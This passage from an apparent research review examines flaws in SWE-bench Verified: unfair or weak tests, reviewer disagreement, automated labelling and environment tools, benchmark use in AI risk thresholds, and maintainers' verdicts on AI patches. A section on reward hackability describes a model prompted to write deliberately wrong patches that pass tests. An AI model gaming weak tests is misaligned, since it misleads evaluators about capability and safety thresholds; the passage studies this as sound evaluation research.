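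The 8% figure also limits how many correct fixes the old tests can have rejected. If GPT-4o wrote correct fixes as often for the removed tasks as for the others, and the tests in Verified made no errors, then the tests for the removed tasks rejected about three-quarters of its correct fixes. The rejection rate over the whole benchmark, r in the earlier formula, would be about one half.

That is probably too high, because the removed tasks included most of the long ones, and GPT-4o would have solved fewer of those even with perfect tests. OpenAI was very likely right that the original benchmark understated what models could do. But some of the doubling came from the change in the mix of tasks, so the old score was probably too low by less than a factor of two.

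### How OpenAI used the score in its risk ratings

OpenAI soon used Verified for its intended purpose. OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, a September 2024 document on the new models' abilities and risks, rates o1-preview and o1-mini as Low on autonomy. The released version of o1-preview solved 41.4% of Verified with Agentless, compared with 28.4% for a nearly finished version that OpenAI had tested earlier. OpenAI said the increase did not affect the rating.

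In January 2025, SWE-bench Verified affected a model's risk rating. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rates o3-mini Medium on autonomy, and cites its result on Verified as evidence that it could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks. The model solved 61% of the tasks when it used OpenAI's own tools for editing files and finding errors. With the Agentless scaffold, it solved 39%, while o1-preview, which OpenAI had rated Low, solved 41.4%.

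Thus, if OpenAI had run o3-mini only with Agentless, its score would have given no reason to rate it above o1-preview. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for o3-mini and the version it ran with tools differed slightly from the one it planned to release. Even so, the 22-point gap between the two scaffolds is larger than the 17 points GPT-4o gained from the removal of faulty tasks.

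OpenAI did not consider o3-mini close to High. The model scored 0% when asked to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI employees. OpenAI suspected this was partly because the model kept trying to use a nonexistent tool, despite repeated corrections. So that result, too, may have understated the model's ability, but for a reason unrelated to the quality of the tasks.

OpenAI soon dropped the autonomy category. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first to use the second version of the framework, which tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI judged that neither model reached High in any of these categories.

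### Anthropic's threshold of half the hard tasks

Anthropic used the difficulty labels more directly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable, includes a checkpoint for models that can do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have stricter security against model theft in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that checkpoint. To test whether a model had reached it, Anthropic used the Verified tasks estimated to take over an hour and set the threshold at more than 50% solved, averaged over ten runs.

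| Model | Date | Hard tasks solved on average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.24 of 45 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48% |

In May 2025 Anthropic counted only 42 of these tasks as valid, probably because the other three were among those that would not run on its systems. It had a second test for the checkpoint, a task from the research group METR in which a model must write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Claude Opus 4 passed the 20% threshold on that test, succeeding in 15 of 46 attempts (about 33%), but stayed below the threshold on the Verified tasks. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic listed only the Verified tasks as a test for the checkpoint.

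The later models were so close to the threshold that one faulty task could have changed the outcome. Anthropic's threshold was an average of more than 22.5 tasks solved, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell 0.8 short. If the tests had rejected a correct fix for the same task in every run, fair tests would have put the model over the threshold. When faulty tests make a threshold harder to reach, a model that should trigger safeguards may not. These 45 tasks came from the group in which OpenAI's reviewers had found the most problems.

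The tasks were also an imperfect match for what Anthropic wanted to measure. Anthropic was interested in jobs that would take one of its entry-level engineers two to eight hours. OpenAI's reviewers had estimated only that the tasks would take over an hour for an engineer who already knew the code, so some of the 45 may take under two hours. With so few tasks, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points as an estimate of how the model would do on similar work.

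By February 2026 the near miss made little practical difference, because Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to the checkpoint. It was more concerned with the next threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for that ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five of them at first answered that the model could already replace such a researcher, or probably could within three months given better supporting software. When Anthropic asked the five to clarify, they all either said they had been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection.

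## What checking by hand cost, and attempts to automate it (2024–2026)

Anyone who wanted more tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, from newer code or other projects, had to repeat OpenAI's manual review. *SPICE* (2025), by Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues at Huawei, estimates that OpenAI's review took about 2,265 engineer-hours. That is just under 27 minutes for each of the 5,097 reviews, or about 24 hours per developer. Because only 500 tasks reached the final set, it works out to about four and a half hours per published task.

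The group also estimated that hand labelling costs about $100,000 per 1,000 tasks. At that rate, the 1,699 tasks would have cost about $170,000, or $340 for each of the 500 that OpenAI published. The estimate of hours appears to cover only the reviews, not the entry test, the training or the time developers spent learning each codebase.

### A second team repeats the review

Oliva and colleagues had first tried to do the same work themselves. They used OpenAI's scales to rate how clear the issues were and how fair the tests were in 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training models that was built like SWE-bench. The seven raters were software engineering researchers with at least three years of professional programming experience.

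They spent a week studying OpenAI's published ratings and comments, meeting daily to settle differences. They then spent seven weeks rating the tasks, with two people on each. A task usually took 20 to 40 minutes. Switching to a new project often added up to two hours, even with a guide to the codebase written by a language model.

The total was 882 person-hours, or 31.5 minutes per rating. At that pace, OpenAI's reviews would have taken about 2,700 hours, so the estimate of 2,265 hours is plausible and perhaps a little low. All the raters reported burnout, though the group did not measure it. Using a moderator to settle disagreements would have increased the time by about a quarter.

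Knowing the project seemed to help the raters agree. They agreed relatively well about tests in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, which they had already discussed at length. Their agreement was lowest in the fourth week, when they reached SQLGlot, which none of them knew well. Oliva and colleagues concluded that large-scale labelling needs people who actively work on each project, something OpenAI had not required of its developers.

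### How far the reviewers agreed

To measure agreement, the group first reduced each rating to a pass (0 or 1) or a fail (2 or 3), as OpenAI had done. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often two reviewers of the same task disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means reviewers agreed less often than chance would predict. Neither team reached 0.67, which Oliva and colleagues took as the lowest acceptable value.

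| Reviewers | Alpha for issue clarity | Alpha for fairness of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei group, week by week | 0.24 to 0.46 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| OpenAI's developers | 0.21 or 0.24 | 0.41 |

The group calculated the second row from the ratings that OpenAI had released, and gives both values for clarity without explaining the difference.

A low alpha does not mean that reviewers usually disagreed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), from a group at Zhejiang University, reuses OpenAI's labels and reports enough about the unanimous ones to reconstruct these counts:

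| Reviewers who objected | Issue too vague | Tests unfair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,049 | 660 |
| One or two | 589 | 718 |
| All three | 61 | 321 |

By these counts, two reviewers gave opposite verdicts on an issue 23% of the time. Alpha is low because most issues passed, so random verdicts would have differed only about 30% of the time. For tests, two reviewers differed 28% of the time, against about 48% by chance. Some of these differences were only one step on the four-point scale, because test ratings of 1 and 2 count as opposite verdicts.

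Alpha and the counts give an estimate of how many tasks would have failed under a majority vote. An alpha of 0.41 for tests implies that reviewers objected to them in about 39% of reviews, or roughly 2,010 times. The 321 tasks that all three reviewers rejected account for 963 of those objections. The remaining 1,050 or so fell on 718 tasks, so about 330 of these must have drawn two objections and the others one. In total, at least two reviewers considered the tests unfair for about 650 tasks, or 38% of the sample. Because the published alpha is rounded, the true share could be about three percentage points higher or lower.

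The same calculation for vague issues gives 12% to 14%. Both majority figures are well below OpenAI's headline figures of 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague issues, but unfair tests were still widespread by any reasonable count.

### What the low agreement means for "verified"

SWE-bench Verified includes only tasks that all three reviewers passed, but with agreement this low, three other reviewers would have chosen a somewhat different set of 500.

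A simple model suggests how different. Suppose each task has its own probability of drawing an objection from a reviewer, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, a and b. For tests, the objection rate and alpha imply that a is about 0.57 and b about 0.87. The model then predicts that all three reviewers pass 39% of tasks and all three reject 19%, which matches the real counts. If three reviewers have passed a task, the chance that a fourth would object is

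a / (a + b + 3) ≈ 13%

By this estimate, a fourth reviewer would have objected to the tests in about 60 of the 500 published tasks, and to the clarity of the issue in about 50. An objection doesn't prove that a task is faulty, but "verified" means only that three people had no serious objection.

Reviewers can also be wrong when they all agree. The Zhejiang group went through the unanimous labels and removed 148 of the 660 tasks (22%) whose tests all three developers had approved, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the issue did not give. It also removed 34 issues that all three had judged clear, even though essential information was available only through links. In one, matplotlib 25859, the puzzling code appears only in linked images, which the reviewers were supposed to ignore.

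The count of 148 unfair tests is probably too high. In the group's own example, from Django, error messages in some commands had lost their normal formatting, and the test checks the full text of one. But that text comes from `argparse`, part of Python's standard library, so a fix that restores the formatting would produce the message without the programmer having to guess any wording. A strict rule about error messages is easy to apply consistently, but it can lead reviewers to mark a fair test as unfair.

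### Labelling tasks with a language model

After 882 hours of rating, Oliva and colleagues built SPICE, a program that has language models apply OpenAI's two scales. SPICE rates each task three times and uses the majority rating.

To judge an issue, SPICE gives the model the issue's text and a checklist of common problems, such as missing context or vague language. The group based the checklist on comments that OpenAI's developers wrote on 20 issues on which all three agreed. To judge the tests, SPICE uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant, which gives the model the files that the gold patch and the tests change, and a compact map of the rest of the code. The model then rates the tests and explains its rating. If it rates the tests less than perfect, it must describe a valid fix that they would reject.

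Oliva and colleagues put the cost at $5.10 per 1,000 tasks, nearly all of it for judging tests, but their figures are inconsistent. They report sending the model a median of 75,000 tokens (pieces of text) to judge one set of tests, yet they calculate the cost from 9,486 tokens for the tests and issue together. Elsewhere they give an upper bound of $0.51 per task, or $510 per 1,000, which would still be about 200 times cheaper than paying people. The Zhejiang group later used SPICE with a newer model to label 5,000 tasks for $38.42, or about $7.70 per 1,000.

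Accuracy was a bigger problem than cost. On 110 tasks, up to ten from each project, SPICE matched the majority of OpenAI's reviewers on 87.3% of issues and 68.5% of tests. If 12% to 14% of issues are judged too vague by majority vote, a program that called every issue clear would be right 86% to 88% of the time on a random sample. A program that called every test fair would be right about 62% of the time. The 110 tasks were not a random sample, so these comparisons are rough, but SPICE's margin over such a program was small at best.

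The group also had its own members re-judge the labels on 48 tasks. Two people checked each label, and a third settled any disagreement. The reviewers accepted 93.5% of the labels for issues and 60% of those for tests. They saw SPICE's verdict and reasons before answering, which may have made them more likely to agree.

SPICE made many of its errors by being too strict and rejecting simple but valid tests. It judged the tests inadequate in 52 of 250 tasks from Verified, although three people had passed every one. Some of those 52 may have real faults, since the 25 leading systems of the time solved them less often than the other tasks, with a median success rate of 32% against 44%. But the gap could also arise because the 52 tasks were harder.

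SPICE's three runs agreed moderately well on tests where people accepted its verdict (alpha of 0.45), but no better than chance where people rejected it (alpha of −0.06). Disagreement between runs can therefore signal an error, so a benchmark builder could send the tasks with split verdicts to a person.

### Newer models still misjudge tests

Better models have only partly helped. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* compares SPICE with the research group's own tool, ExLabel, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name). All four ran on the same models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and judged Python tasks on which OpenAI's three reviewers had agreed. The counts below are calculated from the rates the group reports for GPT-5.6 Luna.

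| Tool | Unfair tests caught (of 56) | Fair tests wrongly flagged (of 109) | Vague issues caught (of 18) | Clear issues wrongly flagged (of 282) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 50 | 26 | 18 | 81 |
| Codex | 17 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| ExLabel | 52 | 23 | 11 | 7 |

The coding agents could explore the whole codebase, yet they missed most of the unfair tests. In Django task 15869, for example, the issue is a request to deprecate the `length_is` feature, and the test requires the exact wording of the warning, much like the test for scikit-learn 14520. Codex and Claude Code found other Django tests that check exact warnings and wrongly concluded that this one was fair.

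ExLabel avoided this mistake by learning from earlier human labels. After judging a task that people have already labelled, its model compares its verdict with theirs and writes down a general lesson, such as not letting tests require details the issue omits. It can also revise or delete old lessons. For each new task, ExLabel gives the model the three most relevant lessons.

These results probably overstate how well all four tools work, because they exclude tasks on which the human reviewers disagreed. ExLabel also had an advantage because it learned from labels that the group had cleaned by the same rules as the test set. On tasks in seven other programming languages, ExLabel with GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly flagged 30% of the fair tests, and SPICE wrongly flagged 48%.

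Automated checkers may also look for different faults. *PAIChecker* (2026) describes a tool that looks for mismatches between an issue and the pull request that supposedly resolves it. Of the 644 tasks that this tool and SPICE both examined, it flagged 281 and SPICE flagged 143, but only 78 were flagged by both. If each had flagged the same number of tasks at random, they would have shared about 62. Passing one check is therefore weak evidence that a task would pass the other.

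### Building environments automatically

Automating the setup of test environments progressed faster. Jimenez and colleagues had set up the environments for SWE-bench by hand, which is one reason it covers only 12 projects. They had to find the right language version, packages and test command for each version of a project, and write code to read its test results.

Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, automated these steps with a system called SetUpAgent. It works in three phases:

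1. A language model reads the project's instructions, its configuration files for automatic testing and any linked web pages, and extracts commands for installing the project and running its tests. SetUpAgent tells the package installer to ignore versions released after the issue's date.
2. The system runs the commands in a clean Docker container. If something fails, the model reads the error message and changes the commands, for up to four rounds.
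3. The model judges whether the installation worked, and the system accepts it only if at least 95% of the project's tests pass.

In a trial on 154 applications, SetUpAgent produced a working set-up for 44, but for only 11 without the second phase, in which it revises its commands. Vergopoulos and colleagues examined five failures and found errors in the build process in all of them. In four cases, the installation instructions were at least two links away. Three of the projects described testing only inside their own Docker containers, which SetUpAgent could not run.

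SWE-Factory, which Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *SWE Data Construction, Automatically!*, divides the work among four agents. One explores the project, one writes the instructions for building a Docker image, and one writes the script that runs the tests. The fourth applies the gold patch, runs the script and sends any errors back to the agent responsible. The system also reuses working set-ups for nearby versions of the same project. With GPT-4.1 mini, it produced 337 valid tasks from 671 issues, but only two when the agents could not see the results of running their scripts.

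Guo and colleagues used exit codes to avoid writing a separate parser for each project's test results. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes. Zero means success and anything else means failure, so the codes from before and after the gold patch are enough to filter the tasks. In a manual check of 1,201 tasks, this method recognised 923 of the 939 valid ones and accepted no invalid ones. The exit code does not show which tests failed or why, so the method cannot distinguish a real bug from a test that crashes because it calls a function that does not exist yet.

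Guo and colleagues also found that the original method of collecting tasks loses the contents of images and other binary files, because patches downloaded from GitHub leave them out. Tests that need those files fail even with the correct fix, so the filter silently discards the task. This affected 22% of the candidate tasks from matplotlib and 30% of those from Pillow, an image-processing package. SWE-Factory downloads the missing files separately.

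The largest of the three efforts, *SWE-rebench* (2025), comes from Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius. Its pipeline groups tasks by project version and has a language model write up to three installation recipes for each group. When an installation succeeds, the pipeline records the exact version of every package. It also runs the tests several times and drops tasks whose results vary. The pipeline now supplies a regularly updated benchmark as well as training data.

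| System | Starting material | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetUpAgent | 8,000 popular Python packages | 885 tasks from 366 projects | About 30 seconds per project, in the trial on applications |
| SWE-Factory | 671 issues from 12 projects in four languages | 337 tasks | $0.047 and 26 minutes per issue |
| SWE-rebench | About 450,000 pull requests from over 30,000 projects | 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects | Not given |

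Each system failed to set up many projects. SetUpAgent worked on 21.6% of the packages' projects it attempted, and SWE-rebench found a working recipe for at least one task in 31%. The SWE-rebench method succeeded on eight of 18 tasks that people had already set up by hand. The remaining tasks therefore come disproportionately from projects that are easy to install, which may not be typical of programming work. Still, GitHub has so many projects that a pipeline can discard most of them and produce far more tasks than SWE-bench contains.

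### A working environment does not make a fair task

All three systems accept a task if its tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. Scikit-learn 14520 meets that condition even though its test requires the maintainers' exact warning. Automatic construction thus repeats SWE-bench's 2023 check across thousands of projects instead of 12, but doesn't remove the faults OpenAI's reviewers looked for.

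Badertdinov and colleagues tried to fill this gap by training a model on OpenAI's labels. On 413 held-out examples, it correctly judged whether the tests were fair 67% of the time and whether the issue was clear 79% of the time. Calling every issue clear would have scored slightly better, at almost 80%. The model caught 42% of the unfair tests and only 20% of the vague issues. The group publishes the model's labels so that users can filter the tasks, and acknowledges that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

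Its successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), covers more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages. It removes unsound tasks using a panel of language models that was first checked against OpenAI's human labels. The human reviewers often disagreed on those labels, which limits any check against them.

Rough labels can still be useful for training, where losing good tasks does little harm. The Zhejiang group trained a small model on solutions to 5,000 SWE-rebench tasks, and it solved 54.4% of SWE-bench Verified. When ExLabel first removed about two-thirds of the tasks, training on the rest raised the score to 66.2%. SPICE removed more than four-fifths, and the score was 57.6%. Rough labels are less suitable for benchmarks, because every faulty task that remains can produce a wrong result for every model tested.

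### What another 500 tasks would cost

If 31.7% of tasks pass review, as in OpenAI's sample, building a second set of 500 tasks like SWE-bench Verified would require reviewing about 1,577 candidates.

| Step | Approximate cost for 1,577 candidates |
|---|---|
| Building environments, at SWE-Factory's rate | $150 |
| Labelling by SPICE | $8 to $800 |
| Labelling by people, at $100 per task | $158,000 |

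The first two rows cover only the fees for using language models, and SWE-Factory's rate comes from 12 well-known projects. Even if both figures are ten times too low, human judgement remains by far the largest expense. Collecting tasks, installing old software and confirming that the gold patch passes have become cheap, but deciding whether a test would accept a different correct fix is still expensive, at least at the standard a benchmark needs.

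A model could reduce the human work by screening candidates first. OpenAI also used AI agents in its 2026 audit of a later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. With GPT-5.6 Luna, SPICE caught 50 of every 56 unfair tests and wrongly discarded 26 of every 109 fair ones. If it performed equally well on a pool where 38% of candidates had unfair tests, the builders would have to collect about 30% more candidates to end up with the same number of fair tests. Collecting them takes little work, and people would have to read about a third fewer candidates. About 8% of the tasks they read would still have unfair tests that the model had missed.

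## Wrong fixes that passed (2024–2026)

OpenAI asked its reviewers to rate how likely the tests were to reject good fixes, but didn't ask whether the tests would accept bad ones. Weak tests are also harder to notice than over-strict ones. A reviewer can see when a test requires an exact error message, but to spot a missing check, they have to imagine a wrong fix that would pass the existing checks.

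From late 2024, several groups tried to work out whether patches that had passed the tests were correct.

### An incomplete fix that passes

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python charting package. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The issue in task 3010 is a request for the function to handle missing values in x or y. The task's test uses data with values missing from both.

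A patch from IBM's SWE-1.0 system removes the missing values from each column separately, then raises an error if the columns have different lengths. The lengths match on the test data, so the patch passed and SWE-bench counted the task as solved. But if a user has ten points and one of them lacks its x value, the patch leaves nine x values and ten y values, and the function raises an error.

### Answers stated in the issue

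In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches that SWE-agent, running on GPT-4, had produced for the original benchmark. Logs confirmed that each patch had passed every test. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch.

| Finding | Patches |
|---|---|
| The issue or its comments stated the solution | 82 |
| Incorrect fix | 32 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 |
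| Change to different files or functions from the gold patch | 9 |
| Correct fix, different from the gold patch | 76 |
| Correct fix, more thorough than the gold patch | 15 |

SWE-agent's official score was 12.47%, or 286 of the 2,294 tasks. Aleithan and colleagues accepted only the 91 patches in the last two rows, which lowered the score to 3.97%. One passage of their paper gives 5.49%, but the counts support the lower figure. Of the 8.5 points lost, stated solutions account for 3.6 and weak tests for 3.4. The other 1.5 points come from 35 tasks listed as solved in the official results but not confirmed in the logs.

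An issue that contains its own solution is a different problem from a weak test. In SymPy issue 16669, the reporter included the exact code needed to fix the bug. A model that copies this code produces a correct patch and rightly passes the tests, but the task then measures little more than copying.

The count of 82 probably overstates copying. It includes solutions that appear only in the comments, which Aleithan and colleagues believed the models could see, although SWE-bench's standard set-up leaves them out. The one-third share also covers only tasks that SWE-agent solved, and a model is more likely to solve a task when it is given the answer. Xia and colleagues read every issue in Lite and found that about 14% revealed the solution.

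Some verdicts on weak tests are also doubtful, because a programmer can sometimes fix a bug correctly in a different file than the developers did. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 differed from the developers' code, and some of those 45 changed a different location.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan and colleagues appear to mislabel one Django patch as incorrect. They reject it because it reverses a dictionary's keys, whereas the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary. In Python, reversing a dictionary produces its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, do the same thing.

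The group also checked SWE-agent's passing patches on the two smaller sets. By the same method, the agent's score fell from 18.0% to 9.3% on Lite and from 22.4% to 10.0% on Verified. On Verified, 37 of its 112 passing patches were for tasks with stated solutions, so OpenAI's review had left many such tasks in the set.

### Gaps in the grading program

Some wrong fixes passed because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch can break behavior tested only in other files and still count as a solution.

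In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing SWE-bench Verified patches from three systems. They ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for trailing spaces, and ran the relevant tests 20 times on the gold patch to exclude any that fail at random. Of the 877 patches, 68 failed a test that the gold patch passes.

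| System | Original score | Score with all developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% |

CodeStory's patch for Django task 13279 was supposed to make Django store session data in an older format. Django's existing function for reading that format could not decode the data the patch wrote, so a test in another file failed. Test failures like this are stronger evidence than a comparison by eye, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and the gold patch passes them.

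UTBoost also found errors in the code that reads test results. SWE-bench uses text patterns to extract test names from a log, and these fail when an entry runs over two lines. For one Django test, it recorded the name as "Regression for #9362", a description printed on the second line. Correcting such errors changed the recorded test lists for 164 of the 300 tasks in Lite and 271 of the 500 in Verified. After the correction, 64 patches that had passed on Lite and 79 that had passed on Verified failed.

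### Adding tests with language models

Researchers use language models to write new tests for faults that the existing tests don't cover, much as Liu and colleagues did for HumanEval. A new test is useful if it passes with the gold patch and fails with the suspect patch.

UTBoost has GPT-4o write the tests, and two of its researchers reviewed each case where the patches behaved differently. They found weak tests in 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. Correcting these and the errors in reading logs exposed 176 wrong patches on Lite and 169 on Verified. The two sets share some tasks, so UTBoost's combined total of 345 is not a count of separate faults.

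Scores fell only slightly, but the leading systems were close together, so their order still changed. On Verified, Amazon's Q Developer Agent went from 55.0% to 53.6% and devlo from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied for first. Rankings changed for 11 of 45 systems on Verified and 18 of 44 on Lite.

A later project with the same lead researcher found far more. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 and worked in two stages:

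1. The model writes tests for the issue, and a program finds lines of code affected by the gold patch that these tests never run. The model then writes more tests to cover those lines.
2. The model writes patches that look plausible and pass the original tests but contain a subtle fault. If one of them also passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it.

In one Astropy task, a file format allows the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The model's patch accepts only "NO" and "no", but it passed the original tests, which cover only those two spellings.

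The group ran its tests on the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring submissions on Verified at the end of 2025. For comparison, it also ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches.

| Tests added | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Patches rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 doubtful tasks | 206 | 1,683 | 11.2 points |
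| SWE-ABS, all tasks | 251 | 2,184 | 14.6 points |

The score of the leading system, TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. OpenHands with GPT-5 fell less, from 71.8% to 61.2%, and moved up from 20th place to 11th.

In the 53 doubtful tasks, SWE-ABS had repeated SWE-bench's older mistake of using some tests that required details specific to the gold patch. The researchers found these tests when they inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, and loosened or removed them before calculating the final figures. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false rejection rate of 10.6%, but, as Wu and colleagues point out, this is the share of tasks with bad new tests. It does not measure how many correct patches the tests rejected.

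### When a different fix is a wrong one

The figures from these methods depend heavily on treating the gold patch as the standard of correct behaviour. In Django task 10973, the issue asks for a new way of passing a database password to another program. The gold patch first converts the password to text. SWE-ABS added a test with a non-text password, which rejected 25 patches that omitted the conversion. Those patches would give an error to a user who sets a number as the password. But the request, as the SWE-ABS group summarises it, does not mention such passwords, and OpenAI's reviewers might have called the new test too wide.

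Wang and colleagues handled this difficulty more carefully. Their tool, PatchDiff, also uses a language model to write tests that separate a submitted patch from the gold patch. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches. They then picked 77 of the 260 and judged by hand whether each patch met the request without causing errors.

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 |
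| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

Half of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the reported issue but broke something else. One of these was CodeStory's patch for SymPy task 22714. SymPy has a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but when a user turned off automatic simplification, it wrongly rejected ordinary points too. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off. Ordinary points then worked and the tests passed, but SymPy also accepted imaginary coordinates. The gold patch corrects the check itself.

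For the 51 uncertain patches, the issues didn't contain enough detail to judge whether the patches were correct. In matplotlib task 25311, a figure could not be saved to a file because it contained an object that Python cannot store. Nobody had specified whether that object should still be available after the figure was loaded again. The submitted patch leaves the object out and sets it to nothing on loading, while the gold patch keeps it available.

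Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong, based on the 22 clear errors and the further patches that failed the developers' own tests. This would inflate scores by 6.4 percentage points (their abstract gives 6.2). The estimate counts every uncertain patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would put the share of wrong patches at about 31% and the inflation at about 18 points. Vague issues, which also cause false rejections, therefore limit how precisely anyone can measure false acceptances.

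*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that 26.8% of the patches that passed all of their tests in Verified failed a new test that the gold patch passed. This figure is therefore more comparable to PatchDiff's 260 differences than to its 22 confirmed errors.

The percentages in these studies cannot be averaged into one error rate because the studies cover different systems and define a wrong patch differently. *SWE-Bench+* covers a single, fairly weak agent, mostly on the original benchmark. Wang and colleagues cover three systems on Verified, and *SWE-ABS* covers 30. The firmest figure for Verified is the 7.8% of patches that failed the developers' own tests, which is a minimum error rate for the three systems Wang and colleagues studied.

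### Patches written to be wrong

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked whether any wrong fix could pass the tests. Weak tests matter for training as well as for benchmarks, because a model rewarded for passing them can learn to write bad fixes.

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately incorrect patches for 49 tasks from Verified and ran the benchmark's tests on them. Wrong patches passed for nine tasks in the first round, and for five more in two further rounds, when the model could see why its earlier attempts had failed. Rajan puts the total of 14 at 28.5% of the sample. The sample covered only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Astropy and Django, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The tests also don't establish that the passing patches are wrong, and that claim relies largely on the model having followed its instructions.

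Even if a task can accept a wrong patch, a model trying to solve it may not submit one. Rajan used the results of 134 public submissions to check whether scores were higher on weak tasks. Among tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had put in the same difficulty band, the submissions scored 14.1 points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35, with a reported margin of error of about ±2.3 points. Of the 134 submissions, 123 scored higher on the weak tasks.

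That margin is too narrow, because all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If those 14 tasks happen to be a little easier, nearly every submission will do better on them. If solve rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between random groups of 14 and 35 tasks would have a margin of error of about 22 points, larger than the gap Rajan found. The result fits the idea that weak tests raise scores, but establishing that would take a larger sample of tasks.

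Rajan also tried to repair 11 of the sampled tasks with new tests written by a language model. A second model judged the repairs and approved them for ten tasks. But when Rajan ran the new tests on the gold patches, 65 of 105 failed. One required Django's `escape` function to do the opposite of what it does. Rajan then discarded the failing tests and asked for replacements, which led to repairs for nine tasks, though the second model still decided whether each remaining test would catch the wrong patch.

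### What project maintainers would accept

Even a patch that behaves correctly may not be good enough for a project to adopt. In a study published in March 2026, METR had four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

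METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the patch on GitHub much as they would a real pull request, and either accepted it or asked for changes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it. METR told them that the patches had passed automatic tests and asked them not to object if a patch lacked new tests.

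Maintainers disagree with one another, and standards change, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged every one of them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's result by this baseline, so if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The baseline is uncertain because a 68% acceptance rate among 47 patches has a margin of error of about 13 points. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

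The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not properly solve the issue, or has bugs.
- **Damage to other code:** the patch solves the issue but breaks something else.
- **Code quality:** the patch is too long, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch only the first two kinds of failure. A patch rejected for its style may still work, so the finding that half would not be merged does not mean that half are wrong. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude Opus 4 had barely more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its unsuccessful patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in that area.

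To check that the result did not depend on small objections, METR also counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores by this standard were still about half their test scores.

The difference is especially large when METR converts the scores into a time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that a model gets right half of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes based on the test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR is cautious about the exact values because few tasks in Verified are very short or very long.

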